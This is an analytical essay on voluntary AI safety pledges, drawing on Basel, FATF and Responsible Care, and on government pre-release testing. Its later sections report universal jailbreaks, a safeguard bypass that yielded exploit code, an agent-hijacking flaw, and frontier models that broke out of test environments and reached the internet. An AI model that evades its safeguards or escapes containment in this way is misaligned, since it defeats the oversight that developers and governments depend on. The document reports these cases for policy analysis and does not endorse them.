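In 1988 the Basel Committee published a rule that banks active abroad should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. An ordinary business loan counted in full, so $100 million of such loans required $8 million of capital. The same amount of home mortgages counted at half its value and required $4 million. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

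The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that regulators in the dominant financial centres, above all the United States, choose a rule for their own reasons, and what happens next depends on whether others gain by copying it. Other countries did gain by copying the bank capital standard, because lenders and investors prefer to deal with banks that look sound, and banks that fell short of the new standard risked looking weak.

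Governments also applied pressure. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard for their banks. The prospect that they would hold foreign banks to it too gave Japan and the other members good reason to negotiate. Host countries could also turn away a bank if its home supervisor, the national authority responsible for its business worldwide, supervised it poorly. Since 1991, US law has generally required adequate supervision at home before a foreign bank can open a branch.

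The Basel standards don't legally bind countries, but they can become binding within them because the Committee's members are supervisors who can order banks to raise capital. The companies that signed at Seoul are in the banks' position, but most of the governments that applauded them had no law to make the commitments binding.

Adoption was weakest where compliance was expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) describes "mock compliance" in four East Asian countries after the 1997 financial crisis. Governments adopted international standards on paper, while banks and officials often carried on as before. Rich countries have also departed from the standards. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept some of the exemptions they had criticised. The Committee's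 last major package, from 2017, was originally due in 2022. The EU applied most of it in 2025, Britain postponed it to 2027, and US regulators had not finished their version by the end of 2025.

Basel also shows the risk of letting firms measure their own risks. The second version of the standard, agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. When US regulators asked 26 banks to estimate the effect, the results implied that their total required capital would fall by about 15%, and the typical bank's by about a quarter. After the financial crisis, the Committee limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its requirement, but this limit is part of the 2017 package that countries have been slow to adopt. AI developers now have more freedom than the banks had, because they choose the threshold as well as the test.

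### The power of a public list

Money laundering is harder to fight with soft norms. In Simmons's account, a country can profit from keeping its rules lax, because dirty money will move there from stricter places. Market pressure will not push the country towards the standard, so other governments have to press it to comply.

Governments coordinate their rules against money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its recommendations include checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments. They are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. Teams from other countries inspect each jurisdiction's laws and practice. Jurisdictions with serious failings go on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan, and the worst cases go on a "black list".

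The FATF cannot fine anyone, but a listing hurts a country because banks elsewhere treat customers from there as riskier. For blacklisted countries, the FATF also calls on governments to require extra checks. Many banks would rather drop the business than pay for the checks.

Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used payments data from the SWIFT network and found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. They found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. Countries often have other troubles when they are listed, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate, but both studies point to a real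 cost. Listing also changes laws. Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with the standard faster than others did.

Changing what happens in practice has proved harder. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure and blacklisting, followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

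AI has no equivalent of the FATF's grey list. Stelling and colleagues' scores are public, but a developer that scores 8% does not lose access to chips, customers or capital as a result. For an AI list to work as the FATF's does, cloud companies, insurers or government buyers would need a reason to treat a low-scoring developer differently, and their own regulators could provide one.

### When the regulated firms write the norm

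The usual objection to voluntary standards is that companies will write ones they already meet, and the safety frameworks support this to a fair extent. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry weaken its standards together.

There is some evidence on the other side. The highest-scoring companies promised things that their rivals did not, with no law requiring it. Frameworks also gave legislators something to work from. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and two years later both California and the EU had made a version of it compulsory for the largest developers. Legislators starting from nothing in 2023 would have had trouble writing a sensible threshold for biological risk. Soft norm writing can therefore produce a common outline quickly, but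 the developers with the most to lose from a demanding threshold have little reason to supply one. (Whether companies kept to what they wrote is a separate matter.)

The newest norms are vaguer than the Seoul text. On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. As summarised in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles are that AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and share its benefits and burdens fairly. They also hold that humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is "common sense".

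It isn't clear who has agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff took part in the work and lists no signatories. The drafting discussions were confidential, and the foundation says it isn't trying to prescribe a regulatory system.

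Each principle comes with practical implications, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), and some of these are more concrete. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. A journalist could check whether a company's product allows that. But the principles set no deadline and don't require companies to publish anything, so nobody will be able to count who has complied the way METR could after Seoul.

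Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Governments may lead the drafting in the next attempt. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester. Burnham has also warned that waiting until the summit in November 2027 would be too slow.

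## Keeping safety promises that cost money or time

Signing a safety norm requires little of a developer, but keeping it can delay a launch or take computing power away from products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting the promised fifth. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

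That promise included a specific amount, and insiders were willing to talk about it. Most safety promises are vaguer, and outsiders can usually see only what the companies publish.

### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the White House also obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), limited its promises about particular models to those more powerful than any yet released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had little to do. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The signatories intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues took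 effect, but nobody was assigned to check whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text, and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. A company got one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and otherwise none. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

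The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and six others between 37% and 47%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies without such models passed automatically |
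| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger listed |
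| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper reports two averages for protecting model weights because its text gives Palantir no points, while its detailed table gives the company full marks. By either average, this commitment had the least evidence behind it.

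Protecting models from theft may not be the promise that companies neglected most. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model and to keep its methods secret, so a low score could reflect secrecy as easily as weak security. The result for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know about it, and a company that offers one would normally advertise it.

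The highest scores also need some discounting. Every company described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. The eight companies that made image or audio models averaged 84% on labelling, the highest average for any commitment, and many of them had adopted a common industry standard for it. Labelling standards partly resemble a coordination game, since a label is more useful if other companies' software can read it.

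The study's main limitation is that it measures only what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so some may have kept other promises without saying so. Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. One asks companies to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying what would be enough, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions. Some companies had judged themselves more generously than the scorers did. Meta counted publishing documents about its models as sharing information, and Salesforce cited a reward scheme that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

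The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to the commitments. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties. To make the commitments' effect easier to see, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done differently.

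### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because researchers could measure what the plants did. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but they assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that fell short, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

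Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US plants have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. They then compared members with other chemical companies through 1996.

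The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than their peers beforehand, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Dirtier companies might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining, they predicted whether a plant's company would join from the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%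 compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

The same researchers found a very different result for accidents in a companion paper, also from 2013. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Responsible Care had no more power to punish plants for accidents than for pollution. But an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The private benefit b in the compliance condition is therefore much larger for preventing accidents. AI developers may likewise keep promises to protect their own systems more faithfully than promises to protect strangers from misuse.

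In the mid-2000s the US association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made certification by outside auditors a condition of membership. One of the two routes to certification built on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's study of more than 3,000 US facilities, found that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than the others did, even after allowing for past performance and for the kinds of facility that sought certification. An auditor could withhold the certificate, which is a mild sanction but more than Responsible Care had at first. The certified facilities in the study had chosen to seek certification, so the result may not fully apply to companies whose trade association requires it.

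All these emissions studies depended on a legal mandate. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal. Without it, researchers would have had to judge Responsible Care from what its members chose to publish, roughly the position Wang and colleagues were in with AI.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House accord, or Joint Commitment, goes somewhat further than the 2023 commitments. It is a single page with four steps:

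1. Each company adopts "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far they act as intended, and to keep them from hacking.
2. An internal team checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor assesses them as well.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews both sets of findings.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

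The accord mentions no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it after consulting the industry, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Asked about misuse of the models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency enforces the US law against deceptive business practices, and could in principle sue a company that misled customers about keeping a public promise.

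Supporters see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it "in many ways a positive step", although it leaves some questions unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Trump argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders have difficulty getting into them. But this also makes it harder for anyone to tell whether the companies are policing themselves.

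Critics object that the wording is vague and that the companies police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI models and said the consequences would grow as the models improved. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The internal controls will matter most when a launch is close. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported on OpenAI company emails. According to Duball's summary, executives had pressed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The company had also ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models was involved in the Hugging Face hack. An internal team like the one described in the accord could raise the same concerns, but the accord does not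 specify whether that team could delay a launch.

Developers have kept signing pledges since. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 November, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had joined French president Emmanuel Macron's call for AI safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power.

### How California makes a company's own promise binding

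SB 53 provides some of the enforcement these pledges lack by letting the attorney general, but no one else, seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

The first public dispute over the law came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework calls for safeguards to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s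 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

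Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were uncertain. The company has acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field at completing tasks autonomously.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. To bring a case, it would probably have to show both what the framework required and what the model could do. OpenAI wrote the framework and had most of the evidence on the model's capabilities. SB 53 doesn't say whether an unclear framework should be read in the developer's favor. If it is, developers will have even more reason to write vague frameworks.

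Still, because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its compliance with a legal duty, and a false statement about that compliance could itself be a violation. Before 2026, a company accused of breaking its framework could ignore the accusation or say that its plans had changed. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who described the law's demands as very low. He summarized the law as letting a developer choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

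SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, but there is a large exception, because the developer can withdraw the promise before breaking it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Promises to pause

The most expensive promise in a safety framework is to stop developing a model if the developer can't make it safe. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to apply the safeguards they required.

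Anthropic has followed costly parts of its framework. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stricter safeguards its framework required in that case. These included extra filters on the model's answers and tighter security for its weights. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, but they did not prevent Anthropic from releasing the model.

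In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause. Under the new framework, it would consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not reach the highest levels of security without help.

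OpenAI had already made its promises conditional in its April 2025 framework, which lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework makes a milder version of the same point, saying that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not adopt them.

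The argument is partly reasonable, since one defector can undo much of the others' restraint. But if several companies make their promises conditional on competitors' conduct, one reckless release could loosen all their safeguards. Each company also decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

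Developers do sometimes pause or shelve work without a binding promise. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. From 20 September to 1 October, it also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Reuters reported that in late September OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Rugaber and colleagues quote Altman as saying on CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

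These pauses show that a leading developer can bear the cost of stopping, at least briefly. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its models had broken out of their test environments, the public was watching, and the company faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. The second pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in mid-November. Pausing for a year, with no recent accident to justify it to investors, would be much harder.

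### When rivals agree to slow down

If stopping alone is too expensive, developers could agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to do so. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

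The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of what customers pay for. They object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves, but not to a company slowing its own work for safety or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees offered this as a reason for governments to support a global slowdown, but the plaintiffs treat it as an early sign of collusion.

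The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court held that a defence under the Act cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. An agreement to release AI models more slowly could face the same objection.

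The plaintiffs also face difficulties. They must show that the companies agreed on something, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough. Four executives who publicly endorse the idea of a slowdown have not necessarily agreed on terms. A court might also treat a shared safety test more leniently than a limit on how fast anyone may develop a model, since technical standards often help customers.

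Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses may have to pay three times the damages. In the testing game described earlier, an agreement to test fully is worth only one point to each developer, so an expected legal cost above one point would outweigh the benefit. Antitrust damages for cooperating on safety could far exceed SB 53's penalty for breaking a safety promise.

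Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. A waiver looked politically unlikely. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies whether it would challenge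 a proposed agreement, but its assurance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Another possibility is a supervised industry body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation, but US law requires most securities brokers to join it. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its rules. Such supervision has helped protect some securities exchange rules from antitrust claims. An AI body that the companies set up themselves would have neither compulsory membership nor that protection unless Congress provided them.

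## Testing what models can do before release

Governments already do some of the testing that the proposed industry body would take on. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain test frontier models by agreement with their developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to models. A government may be able to test a model without having the right to demand access to it, and even a right to demand access may not include the right to stop the model's release.

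### How a government evaluation works

In late 2024 the British institute and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave both teams access before it released the model on 22 October. In tests like this, government staff usually use the model through the developer's servers and do not receive its weights, so the developer controls which version they can test and for how long.

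Testers often want a version of the model with some safeguards removed, because a commercial model will normally refuse to help plan an attack, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether it could have helped. CAISI's newest agreements allow developers to supply models with reduced or missing safeguards, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. Testers also examine the finished product to find out how much work an attacker would need to get past its safeguards.

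The 2024 tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards. The teams set the model practical tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, and compared its results with those of earlier models. The model completed 36% of the British team's apprentice-level cyber tasks, against 29% for the best of those earlier models. Publicly known techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, worked in most cases.

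Failing such a test is weaker evidence of what a model can do than passing it. In April 2026 the British institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of the runs, which no model had done before. But a model with a one-in-five chance of success would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, and testers could wrongly conclude that it was unable to complete the attack. The simulation also had no defenders, so a success does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

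The testers then send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. No voluntary agreement requires it to fix a flaw or delay a launch. It usually summarises the results in the safety report it publishes with the model. The two governments published their own report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after customers started using it.

### What voluntary testing has delivered

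CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years.

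Some of this testing led developers to change their products. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened the protections in response. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

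The British institute found jailbreaks of that kind, called universal jailbreaks, in every system it tested, but they have become harder to find. Its experts needed ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. The institute's testing probably contributed to this, although developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards.

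In all these cases, the developer wanted to fix the problem and could do so with modest effort. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release at all would be a much harder test of a voluntary scheme, and neither institute has publicly reported such a finding.

The American side of the arrangement has also become less stable. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

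By October the administration had renamed the US AI testing agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Without published results, outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right.

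### When testers got access late or not at all

Developers have not always given testers access in time. After the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British government said that leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had provided anything close to pre-release access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release.

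The European Commission waited longer than the British institute for access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic launched the model in April 2026, and the Commission confirmed an access agreement around 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The British institute had published its test results in April. The EU had by far the stronger law, but its power to demand access had not yet taken effect, so the Commission had to negotiate.

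Another government can also interfere with a voluntary arrangement. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The request alone put Britain's early access at risk, even though Britain had spent three years building what may be the best government testing team in the world.

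### The June 2026 order

The executive order of 2 June was meant to make early access in the United States more regular. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark that determines which models the order covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

A developer can then take part in three ways, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It can also help choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to the model. Because the criteria are secret, a developer has little basis for challenging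 the government's decision that its model is covered.

The length of the access period was negotiated. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The models must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed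 logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

Axios reported in September that even the companies that saw the framework were essentially relying on their memory of it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies the White House did not brief have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they have not seen.

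On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

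Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its test questions, they could end up in the data that developers use to train models, which would make the scores meaningless. The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework. But that risk is a poor reason to hide which companies may take part, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision.

### Blocking a model without a testing law

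On 2 June Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory clearance. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, even inside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of the most capable models on the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

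The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

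Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though this too is according to Anthropic. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

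The legal basis for the order was shaky. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling chip exporters that they need a licence for a particular customer. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this order's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department had previously advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

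The episode shows that the US government can halt a leading model within hours, and that this power needs a published standard. Nobody outside the government knew how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a ban, or whether a competitor with the same weakness would face one. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

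### Why developers take part

Testing by a government team gives a developer access to expertise on weapons and hacking that few companies have. The developer loses little time if it does its own final checks during the same 30 days. A 90-day review, as in the May draft, would be much harder to fit around a launch, so fewer companies might volunteer for it.

The government is also an important customer, so falling out with it can be expensive. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that the designation led some people to suspect that the June order was singling the company out.

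A good result helps a developer's reputation too, since customers may trust a government tester's findings more than the company's own claims. Anthropic quoted CAISI's favourable verdict in the post announcing Fable 5's return. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it sees testing as more than a burden.

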